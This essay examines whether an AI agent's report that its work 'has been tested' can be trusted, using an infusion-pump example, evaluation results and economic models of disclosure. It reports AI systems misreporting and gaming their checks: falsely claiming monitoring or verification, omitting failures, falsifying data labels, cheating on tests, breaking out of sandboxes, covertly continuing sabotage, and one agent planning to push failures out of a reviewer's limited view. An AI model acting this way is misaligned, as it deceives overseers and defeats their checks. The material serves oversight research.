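# Whether a persuasive machine can be trusted to report the safety of its own designs

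## What does the claim "it has been tested" assert?

AI systems now write software, run experiments and help to build later AI systems. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a long task by itself, running programs and editing files as it goes, usually finishes by writing a summary of what it built, how it checked the result and whether anything is still wrong. The *overseer* is the person or body that then decides whether to use what the system made. The *design* is the thing it made, such as a program, a device, an experiment or another AI model, and a *self-report* is the system's statement about its own work. The worth of a self-report about safety is doubtful because the system's training may have rewarded favourable verdicts and because the system is good at producing text that convinces people.

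Suppose a medical device firm asks an AI system to write the control software for a hospital infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The system hands over the code and says "it has been tested". The firm's head of safety must decide whether pumps running this code may go to a ward. She did not watch the work, and she can't read all the code in the time she has.

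Problems with real pumps give her reason to worry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates them, issued guidance on infusion pumps in 2014 after reviewing recalls and reports of harm. The most frequent problems included software error messages, failed alarms, and pumps that delivered too much or too little fluid. Manufacturers sometimes gave the cause as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of those cases to design problems that they could have corrected during development.

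### Five claims in one sentence

"It has been tested" is a passive sentence with no agent. The words don't name who tested, or what, or under which conditions, and a busy reader fills in the blanks generously. Filled in, the sentence makes five claims:

1. Someone ran tests.
2. The tests ran on this version of the software, the one that will go into the pump.
3. The tests covered the conditions in which the pump could hurt a patient.
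4. The report includes all the results.
5. The results support the conclusion that the pump is safe to use.

The head of safety needs all five. Any of them can be false while the sentence still sounds true, and in some cases the sentence is still literally true. The FDA asks manufacturers for much the same breakdown. It recommends that, for each test behind a safety claim, they describe the tested unit and its relation to the finished device, explain how the set-up simulates clinical use, and give explicit acceptance criteria, the results, an analysis of them, and a conclusion.

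The claim "it has been tested" asserts, at minimum, that someone ran a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May, describes a similar basic claim that turned out to be false during ordinary work inside the company. A user asked the model to watch several proposed code changes and repair any that failed their automatic checks. For more than a thousand turns, the model kept reporting in its status lines that monitoring was under way. At various points the helper process meant to do the monitoring had exited, had never started, or was reading the wrong source of data, and the user kept finding the failures first. When asked directly whether it was really monitoring, the model said no. It had been treating the launch of a helper as proof that the helper was still watching.

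At one point in the same session, the checks were "green", meaning passed, but they had run before another change went in, so the result applied to an earlier version of the code. In the pump case, the system might test the code on Tuesday, alter the timing of the keypad routine while fixing a display bug on Wednesday, and then report Tuesday's passes. People do this too. In the system card for its later models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) had to correct its account of one benchmark because it had described a grading change that the published scores did not yet reflect.

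Next, coverage. An easy test of a pump runs salt water through it at a middling rate in a quiet laboratory. The hazards on the FDA's list lie elsewhere: a kinked tube that blocks the line, a battery that runs down unnoticed, a nurse who strikes a key twice, so that 5 becomes 55. The agency wants evidence at the limits of the operating range, and under the changes of temperature, pressure and fluid thickness that a pump will meet in use. An agent can miss the point of a test without writing anything false. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wanted a live scan run in order to check the arithmetic on the resulting bill. After a long series of repairs to get the scan working, Claude announced that it had completed successfully, which was true, and asked whether there was anything else. It had not looked at the bill. (How far even well-chosen tests can reach is a separate difficulty.)

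A report can also leave out failures. Suppose the system runs the pump's alarm test forty times and the alarm stays silent twice. It then runs the test again, gets a pass, and reports only that the alarm test passes. To test for such omissions, Anthropic built an evaluation that gives a model the record of a coding session that went partly wrong, with failing tests or missing features, and asks for a summary without asking about problems. All the earlier Claude models Anthropic tested often left the failures out. For pump software, the FDA asks for a list of every known remaining fault, with its symptom, its place in the code, the repair, the result of a search for the same mistake elsewhere, and the reason the fault could not cause harm.

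The last step is drawing a conclusion from the results. A pump that delivers too much drug for ten minutes and too little for another ten may still have an almost perfect average flow over the hour. Another of Anthropic's evaluations sets a similar trap in a small data set, where some measurements are broken and the code counts them as zeros, which skews the average. When the model failed, it had usually noticed the odd handling but reported the number anyway.

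Companies' own safety documents can fail at this step as well. Anthropic argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but an overseer can judge it only by its support. That's why the FDA recommends that pump makers submit a *safety case*, which consists of a claim about the device, the evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough. "It has been tested" implies a claim and alludes to evidence, but gives no argument connecting them.

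### Error, selection and lying

A system can produce the same misleading sentence through honest error, selective reporting or lying. It makes an honest error if it misreads a log and takes a failed alarm test for a pass. It reports selectively if it mentions thirty-eight passes but omits two failures, which gives a false overall impression even though every statement is true. It lies if its own records show that the alarm failed and it writes that the alarm passed so that the pump gets approval.

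The clearest evidence of lying so far comes from staged situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran leading models as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations, and describe cases in which the agents covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence later events.

Selection can be just as deliberate. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude Opus 4.8 found very rare attempts by the model to get around an automatic reviewer. In one case, the reviewer was a language model that saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the session's record and kept sending Claude back to work because some tests were failing. Claude reasoned that the reviewer was wrong about those tests. It planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce a large volume of clean output, none of which had to be false, so that the earlier failures would scroll out of the reviewer's view.

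Some real cases are hard to classify. A researcher using Claude Opus 4.8 doubted the label on a data set and asked for a check on which model had produced the data. Claude sent a helper to investigate, which could not find out and offered a guess, marked as a guess. Claude checked a couple of side facts, dropped the caveat and reported the guess with the words "I verified this myself". The guess was wrong. Anthropic classifies this as fabrication, though Claude had verified the side facts and left only the main question unchecked. Whether it was a lie depends on what the system "knew" when it wrote the sentence, which can't be determined from the sentence alone.

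Asking a model about a problem afterwards doesn't fully settle whether it already knew of the problem, either. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI-focused publication Transformer, mentions users of Claude Opus 4.5 who found glaring problems that the model had not raised but identified at once when they asked. This shows that the model could find the problems, but not that it had already found them and kept quiet.

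The difference matters because the remedies differ. A second, careful look will often catch an honest mistake, and demanding the complete logs defeats selection, but neither is safe against a liar who can edit the logs. A run of flattering mistakes is good evidence of bias but rather weak evidence of lying, because sincere errors can also be consistently flattering. Some innocent mistakes are unflattering. Anthropic also had to correct the summary of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card because it gave one risk as "low" where the body of the document had "very low", which made the company's own product look worse. But Transformer reports a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were, and the alignment researcher Seth Herd told the magazine that he takes this for delusion rather than deceit.

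### How a machine can have an interest

A machine can have something to gain without having feelings or schemes. Imagine a shop that tries out slightly different bathroom scales on its customers, keeps the ones they rate highest, and orders more like them. After enough rounds, the shop will stock scales that read a little light. The scales have no motives, but their readings lean towards what customers hope to see, so a doctor should discount them much as she would discount a flattering friend's estimate.

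Language models are trained in roughly this way. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, and developers then adjust it using feedback. In one method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and training shifts the model towards answers it predicts they would prefer. (Anthropic says that it pays workers to make these choices.) In another method, the model writes code, a set of tests scores it automatically, and training makes the steps that led to a pass more likely. The *grader* is the person, program or other model that gives the score.

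Suppose a grader compares two reports on the pump and can't check either. One states that all tests passed, while the other states that the alarm failed twice at the lowest flow rate, for reasons still unclear. The first probably looks like better work. Training on many thousands of such comparisons makes the model more likely to write the first kind of report, whether or not it has anything that could be called a motive. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that this kind of training "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work".

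A reporter is an *interested party* if it gains from a particular verdict, or if its training shaped it as though it gained. It need not plan, but a system that plans and picks its words to suit a particular overseer is more dangerous, because it can adapt when the overseer changes the check. Early training runs of Opus 4.8 hint at something in between. Anthropic found the model reasoning about graders that nobody had mentioned. When asked to add a post to a shop's social media schedule, for example, it listed what "the grader probably checks". Anthropic worried that the model, at that stage, put the appearance of success ahead of actual success. It saw no clear cases of such explicit reasoning in the finished model, which was also much more likely than its predecessors to report flaws in its code.

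That improvement suggests that training can also favour candour, because a grader who knows about the silent alarm can mark down every report that fails to mention it. Whether training does so depends a great deal on how much the grader can see.

### Where the question arises now

The most common and simplest case is an agent reporting on code that it wrote. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), a news story on Anthropic's August risk report, says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's production systems. Each change Claude writes comes with some account of what Claude checked.

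More rarely, a model reviews the *safety assessment* of a model much like itself. A safety assessment is an overall judgement of how likely a design is to cause harm. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, a near-final draft of its findings on Opus 4.8's alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its makers intend). It also gave Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Anthropic published the answer and called the review an experimental source of extra assurance.

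The stakes are highest when a model helps to build and assess its own successor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out the aim of building an automated AI researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's agents already produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work. A bias in one model's reports could then carry over into the next model's training. Transformer compares this to the telephone game: after a few generations, an instruction to check work carefully becomes an instruction to make the work look carefully checked.

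In his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

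Quotations often stop before that proviso, as Gizmodo has pointed out. They also tend to drop the essay's first sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not arguing against building it. But his proviso requires the machine to *tell* people how to control it, not only to obey them. Its instructions would be a self-report, given to overseers who by then could hardly work out the answer for themselves. Good also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, so people would need a true answer from each new generation.

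## How often do AI systems misreport their own testing, and why?

To measure how often an AI system's self-reports are false, a tester needs to know what happened without relying on the report. Testers usually do this by making something go wrong on purpose. They break a tool, set an impossible task, or hand over the record of a job that half failed, then ask for a summary and compare it with what happened. For the infusion pump, a tester would unplug the alarm before the AI system ran its alarm test, then read its report.

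Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, give this comparison a formula. Call the user's goal g, the full record of the agent's actions τ, and its final report R. A function Φ takes the goal together with either the record or the report, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Both sides of the inequality can only be 0 or 1, so it holds only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. (The term "upward" comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their bosses.) The formula doesn't account for intent, so an agent that misreads an error message counts as a deceiver, as does one that hides it. The resulting rates therefore mix honest errors with lies.

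### When the task cannot be done

Guo and colleagues built 200 small office tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and gave them to eleven models in wide use in 2025. Each task contained an ordinary obstacle. In one group, the researchers told the model that everything it needed was in an attached file, but they had disabled every tool that could open it. An honest response would report that the file wouldn't open. Kimi-k2, a Chinese model, failed to report the problem in 97.5% of these tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, but still failed to report it in 27.5%.

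The rates were higher still when the file opened but didn't contain what the agent needed. In another group, the folder held an unreadable file and a readable one with a similar name. GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without telling the user 90% of the time, while Llama-3.1-405B rarely did. When the job began with a download the agent couldn't perform, many agents wrote their own file and presented it as the download.

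The users in these tasks never hinted that they wanted anything but the truth, and the scoring was lenient. GPT-5, acting as judge, passed any agent that admitted to guessing, and even one that hinted inside the invented file that its contents were synthetic. But some tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which left the agent no place to say that a file wouldn't open. Guo and colleagues found that strict formats made deception much more frequent, and that rewording the prompt to discourage it helped only a little. A pump maker's test form with boxes for "pass" and "fail" but none for "could not run" would create the same problem.

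Those models are old by now, and later ones do better on many such tests, though progress has not been steady. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's models a programming task that had no solution. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5 that the model lied about completing the task in 29% of samples. The older, less capable GPT-5.4 had done so in 7%, and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10%.

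Apollo saw no deceptive actions from GPT-5.5 on its other tests of covert behaviour, which it defines as strategically misstating, omitting or hiding something that users or developers would think important. The 29% result therefore seems to reflect a specific fault in the model's claims to have finished work, rather than a general tendency to deceive. That fault is still a problem for an overseer who has to act on the model's claim that something has been tested.

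### When the work partly failed

An overseer will more often receive work that mostly succeeded but has a few failures. Anthropic's test of coding summaries, described earlier, comes closer to this situation. The sessions included failing tests, missing features, and design decisions that the agent had made without approval. Some requests for a summary were neutral, while others began with "Looks like you did a great job!"

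Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems 3.7% of the time, against 27.6% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. (Anthropic calls this a five-fold drop, but its own figures show a drop of about seven and a half times.) Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for software engineers, cites dishonest-summary rates from Anthropic's June system card of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. If the two system cards used the same test, the rate fell more than seventeen-fold from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, then stayed roughly level in the next model, Fable 5.

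This is the best evidence that misreporting can fall a long way within a few model generations, but it has two limits, which Anthropic acknowledges. The model was summarising sessions it had not produced, although the record presented them as its own, and it may be less frank about failures that really are its own. The sessions were also shorter than many of those in which misreporting occurs in practice. Opus 4.8's false monitoring reports, for example, came in a session of more than a thousand turns.

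Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model never to report a false number on the evaluation with faulty measurements in a small data set. Claude Opus 4.5 had been especially prone to noticing the problem and reporting the result anyway. In a third evaluation, which tested for carelessness, Anthropic wrote small, deliberately misleading programs and asked for the final value of a variable. In such a program, for instance, one function might silently cap a value that another passes to it. To answer correctly, a model has to follow the value from file to file rather than guess from the function names. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 had answered wrongly 25% of the time. A report on pump software should correctly describe a hidden cap of this kind on the dose.

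Anthropic describes these as relatively simple "toy" evaluations. Once a model gets a perfect score, the overseer can't use them to learn whether the next model is any better, or whether the same model would do as well on a program of realistic size.

### Invented data and everyday work

An AI system that runs experiments can also make up the data. Apollo tested for this by giving models a simulated research project on AI welfare that included labeling data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36% of 100 runs. Its successor did so in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

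Apollo also did 20,000 control runs with Astra in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would later harm the welfare of models. Astra produced no false labels. At the earlier rate, about 34 runs would have been falsified, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Explaining what the data were for apparently changed the model's behavior. When Apollo asked follow-up questions after a falsification, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a human or withheld the correction, so asking whether it was sure about the labels would not have helped in those cases.

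Figures from everyday work are far lower. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of serious misbehaviour at about one in 400 real coding tasks from its own employees. "Serious" here means something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. That includes uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service as well as making up research results, so the rate for false reports alone must be lower. The news site Forkast describes one of the cases in OpenAI's system card, in which the model updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when nobody had done the work.

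For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks. It kept each conversation up to the last step, had the new model write that step, and used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. A judge asked to pick the genuine session out of each pair chose the replayed one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. An automated monitor then flagged misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Sol's rate in the earlier count was nearly twice this, so such rates describe a model on a particular set of tasks.

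Milder flags were much more common, occurring on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical examples of mild misbehaviour, but the flags also cover other kinds. The monitor worked from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before acting or answering, so it could miss a false report that left no trace there.

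The same model falsifies data in a third of staged runs but seriously misbehaves in few ordinary ones, partly because staged tests make sure that something goes wrong. In everyday use, the rate of hidden failures is how often something goes wrong multiplied by how often the model then hides it. Suppose that 2 pump tests in 100 fail and the system hides a tenth of the failures. Only one report in 500 is then false, but the head of safety needs the report most when a test has failed, and one in ten of those reports is false.

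### Breaking the rules and hiding it

Breaking the rules of a test and misreporting the result are separate faults. A system might switch off a failing alarm check, against instructions, and say so in its summary. The overseer can then switch the check back on and ask why it was disabled. Another system might follow every instruction and still describe a failed check as a pass. Many published rates of "cheating" count only rule-breaking.

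The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, published such rates in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action outside the scope of a task, or against its rules, to reach the goal by an unintended route. The tests were cybersecurity exercises with clear limits, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. An automated monitor read each run and marked any attempt. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for the five models, with 475 runs each:

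| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the monitor misses some attempts. The order within the OpenAI models means little, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by about six runs. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and concluded that the details of training matter a good deal. It also says that, as far as it knows, no cheating has gone undetected in its published capability results, because people review the records by hand.

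When AISI then asked the models what they had done, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be lying, but the models often mentioned the action and called it permitted, which AISI thinks may be a misunderstanding of the rules. In either case, an overseer who asks "did you do anything prohibited?" will get a wrong answer. She will do better to ask for a list of actions and compare it with the rules herself, although this still fails if the model leaves an action out.

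GPT-5.6 Sol's misreporting is harder to excuse. Forkast reports that in testing, the model often played down or omitted its cheating in summaries for the user while calling the same conduct cheating in its chain of thought. Since the model described the conduct correctly in its reasoning, a misunderstanding of the rules can't explain the misleading summaries.

Cheating can also make a test's results unreliable. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to a set level such as 50%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating. METR considered none of these values reliable. The model also had the highest cheating rate of any publicly available model METR had tested,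 but in AISI's exercises it cheated slightly less than GPT-5.4. The two organisations used different tasks, and a model's rank on one set is evidently a poor guide to its rank on another.

Rule-breaking has since fallen sharply in at least one company's tests. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The two most recent smaller models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did so in 3.3% and 5.1%.

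The results are encouraging because each scenario combined a blocked task with a forbidden workaround, and the newest models mostly left the task unsolved rather than use it. The results don't cover what the models told the user afterwards. A model that follows the rules has no violation to hide, but it still has to report that it didn't complete the task.

### Why the reports lean towards success

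Anthropic thinks early versions of Claude gave misleading reports because they hadn't noticed the problem, but that this explanation becomes less adequate as the models improve. Newer versions increasingly notice the problem and still don't tell the user, perhaps because they focus too narrowly on the task or because the new information would be inconvenient to act on.

Training could produce that habit through *reinforcement learning*, the scoring method described earlier, and a little algebra shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose the model has failed at a task. The grader gives 1 point for a success that it believes in and 0 for an admitted failure. It catches a false claim with probability q, and then takes away c points. A false claim of success earns, on average,

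(1 − q) − qc

while honesty earns 0. The false claim therefore pays whenever c is less than (1 − q)/q. A grader that catches half of all false claims has to deduct more than 1 point for each one to make honesty the better policy. If it catches one in ten, it has to deduct more than 9. If it deducts nothing and merely withholds the point, lying pays at any detection rate short of certainty. Real training is messier than this, and a developer can also give points for an honest admission. But the calculation makes clear why accidentally impossible tasks are so harmful in training: no honest attempt at them ever earns the point, so every reward goes to a claim that the grader should have rejected.

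A model trained this way might pick up a crude habit, such as claiming success whenever it gets stuck. It might instead learn a more general habit of working out what the grader can see and satisfying that. This second habit, often called *reward-seeking*, is a bigger problem for an overseer because it would carry over to whatever check she uses.

During training, Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in its reasoning about how its work would be graded. In one case, it speculated about the checks on a shop's social media post. Most cases arose in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, perhaps because a bare machine with only one usable application suggested a test. Some of the speculation was harmless. In one task, the model had to pick out website visitors who had requested a demonstration. It could have identified the request by name or by number, and it considered which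 the grader would prefer, though both would have worked.

In another, more revealing case, a user wanted a lesson to go live on a certain date, but the computer's clock showed that the date had already passed. Opus 4.8 guessed that the grader's clock might show an earlier time and considered how to satisfy that grader. An assistant that cared about the user's purpose would have asked the user what to do.

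In a biological-risk test, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safety training was given a task with two conflicting requirements. The model favoured the one that was easier to check, because an error there would be "definitely marked wrong", while the grader probably couldn't verify the other. This is the same reasoning as in the calculation with q. It was a single transcript from a sample of 780, and Anthropic found no clear signs in the sample that the model was deliberately underperforming.

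OpenAI tracks *verbalized metagaming*, its term for reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It saw a slight increase during Astra's training, which varied with the data set, and had seen the same with GPT-5.6 Sol. The finished Opus 4.8 showed no clear cases. Later training may have removed the tendency, or the model may only have stopped writing such reasoning down, a possibility OpenAI warns of for its own models.

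A model that thinks about graders also doesn't necessarily write more false reports. Opus 4.8 speculated about graders during training, yet it made fewer misleading claims about success than earlier models. Reward for apparent success is a good explanation for why reports would be too favorable, but nobody has yet shown how much of the measured misreporting it causes.

OpenAI attributes most of the misconduct it sees in coding work to two simpler causes: the model is eager to finish, and it reads instructions loosely, treating anything not expressly forbidden as allowed. OpenAI had already noted in its card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. A test of Astra by the UK institute fits this account. In simulated cybersecurity challenges where the stated scope didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge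 in 60 of 499 runs. When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

That is a large effect for a sentence or two of instruction, similar to the effect of telling Astra what the data labels were for. It suggests that the pump firm should state what a report must contain and how a false one could harm a patient. But the prompts that Guo and colleagues tried on older models helped much less, and a clear instruction removes only misconduct that comes from not understanding what the overseer wants.

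### Conduct in safety research

False reports could be especially damaging in AI safety research, where developers may use one model's findings to decide how to train or control the next. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models for AISI. They placed the models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and gave them opportunities to undermine the work. None did so unprompted. The two newest, Mythos Preview and a preview of Opus 4.7, hardly ever refused to help, though all four sometimes completed only part of a task.

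In a second test, the researchers started each model in the middle of a session whose earlier steps had begun to sabotage the research. An honest assistant would stop, and preferably say what had happened. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and the Opus 4.7 preview in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output did not match its reasoning, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign of covert sabotage. Forkast similarly reports that in 76% of the sessions in which GPT-5.6 Sol continued the sabotage, it reasoned about doing so and did not disclose it.

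These results are compatible. The models showed no tendency to start undermining safety research, which is evidence against the more alarming theories of what they want. But when a session had already gone wrong, a few continued in the same way and concealed it. Kirk and colleagues found that the models seldom recognised that someone else had produced the earlier steps, so the second test may indicate how they would handle their own misconduct.

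The institute later ran its tests for unprompted sabotage on Astra and again found none. Anthropic has widened its alignment tests to include impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios.

The newest models deserve less credit for these figures if they behave well because they suspect a test. Apollo, which had three days with Astra, found that the model voiced such suspicions in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its twin Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude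 models.

When OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks, it excluded every case in which either model said it suspected it was being tested. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated suspicion can't explain the improvement. Suspicion that the models left out of their reasoning might explain it, and an overseer can't easily measure that.

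## How far should an interested party's claim change an overseer's mind?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives an exact answer if the overseer can supply three numbers. One is her *prior*, how likely she thought the design was to be safe before she read the report. The other two are how often the AI system would report "tested and passed" for a safe design and for an unsafe one.

Suppose the head of safety at the pump firm thinks, from the firm's record with similar software, that the code is 70% likely to be safe. The system reports "tested and passed" for 95% of safe designs and 10% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such designs, 665 of the 700 safe ones would get this report, and so would 30 of the 300 unsafe ones. Since 665 of the 695 favourable reports would describe safe designs, her belief should rise from 70% to about 96%. But if the system gave the same report for 80% of unsafe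 designs, 240 unsafe designs would get it, and her belief should rise only to about 73%.

The report has the same wording in both cases. What differs is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the report is if the design is safe than if it is unsafe. It is 9.5 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

P(safe | report) / P(unsafe | report) = [P(safe) / P(unsafe)] × [P(report | safe) / P(report | unsafe)]

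In the first case, odds of 7 to 3 that the pump is safe become about 22 to 1. That may still be too low for a machine that pushes drugs into a vein, since about one favourable report in 23 would describe an unsafe pump. A report that is equally likely whether the pump is safe or unsafe has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the overseer's odds, however well written it is.

An unsafe design can get a favourable report in two ways: the tests miss the fault, or they find it and the report hides it. If the tests miss a share m of dangerous faults, and the system hides a share h of those they find, the false-report rate is

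m + (1 − m)h

Suppose the tests miss 40%. In Anthropic's tests of coding summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a dishonest summary about 65% of the time. At that rate, the head of safety's confidence should end up at 74%. Claude Opus 4.8 left out important problems less than 4% of the time, which would raise her confidence to 84%. A perfectly honest system would raise it to 85%, so with Opus 4.8 nearly all of her remaining doubt comes from the tests. Rates from coding sessions may not carry over to pumps, so this is only an illustration.

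This arithmetic treats the false-report rate as fixed. But an interested party can adjust its reports to how the overseer interprets them, and economists have worked out the results under several sets of rules.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different decision. In the model, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth.

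Suppose, for example, that the pump's quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The head of safety wants to use the pump in a share of wards equal to its quality, but training has tilted the AI system towards a share 0.1 higher. Exact reports can't last, because if she believed them, the system would add 0.1 to each, she would learn to subtract it, and the system would add more. The most detailed reports that remain stable use just two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", to which she responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. If the quality is exactly 0.3, the system favours a share of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It does better with the lower message when the quality is below 0.3 and with the higher message when it is above.

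For a tilt of b, the boundary lies at 1/2 − 2b. It reaches zero when b is 1/4, and at that value or above, nothing the system writes should influence the overseer.

The overseer can learn even less from the system's claim when her decision is yes-or-no. If the system gains from approval whether or not the pump is safe, it will say whatever wins approval in both cases, so its words alone can't change her decision. But this result depends on the conflict of interest. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives the two extremes. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, but if one's gain is always the other's loss, talk is worth no more than babbling. An AI system whose training has made it favour accurate reports could therefore be worth believing on its word alone, but the overseer can't use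 cheap talk theory to find out whether she has such a system.

### Withholding without lying

The result changes if the reporter can keep quiet but can't lie. Frechette (2017) describes an experiment with an urn that holds two blue balls and one red. The receiver wins $2 for guessing a ball's colour correctly, and the sender wins $2 whenever the receiver says red. In theory, the receiver learns nothing if the sender may say anything, but learns the ball's colour if the sender must either tell the truth or stay silent. The sender will say so when the ball is red, so silence means it is blue.

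Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) makes the general argument with the example of a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows how many. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Buyers assume the worst consistent with what he tells them, so his best policy is to tell them everything he knows.

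By this reasoning, if the pump's report gives results for flow and battery but none for the alarm, the head of safety should assume that the alarm failed. But Grossman assumes that the seller knows the truth, that telling it costs nothing, and that anyone can check his statements afterwards for free. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport them, and adds the condition that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

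Silence means much less if the system may not have run the test at all. Suppose the alarm is 70% likely to work, and the system reports every pass and no failures. If it always runs the test, silence proves that the alarm is broken. If it runs the test nine times in ten, silence leaves a 19% chance that the alarm works. If it runs the test only half the time, the chance is 54%, and an overseer who took silence to mean failure would reject many sound pumps. To make silence informative, she needs a record the system can't edit, showing which tests it ran.

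Grossman also considers goods whose quality is too costly to verify even after the sale. If buyers can see whether the product breaks down, a warranty against breakdown can replace disclosure, and buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI system has no money to pay out on a warranty, but the company that supplies it does.

### Passing by luck

Milgrom's second model is closer to what an overseer usually faces. The salesman has N pieces of data, but the buyer has time for only k of them. In equilibrium he shows the k most favourable, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he showed her. But the buyer needs to know N, and Milgrom mentions the case in which she can't verify it without exploring it.

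Suppose the alarm has a fault that depends on timing, so that it passes any single test by luck 5% of the time, while a sound alarm passes 95% of the time. If the system runs one test and it passes, the likelihood ratio is 19, and belief rises from 70% to about 98%. Now let the system run the test up to 20 times and report only "the alarm test passed". The chance that a faulty alarm gets at least one pass is

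1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A sound alarm is almost certain to pass at least one of the twenty tests. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, and the overseer's belief that the alarm is sound should rise only to 78%, although the system has written nothing false. If she saw the full record of one pass and nineteen failures, she would know that the alarm was broken.

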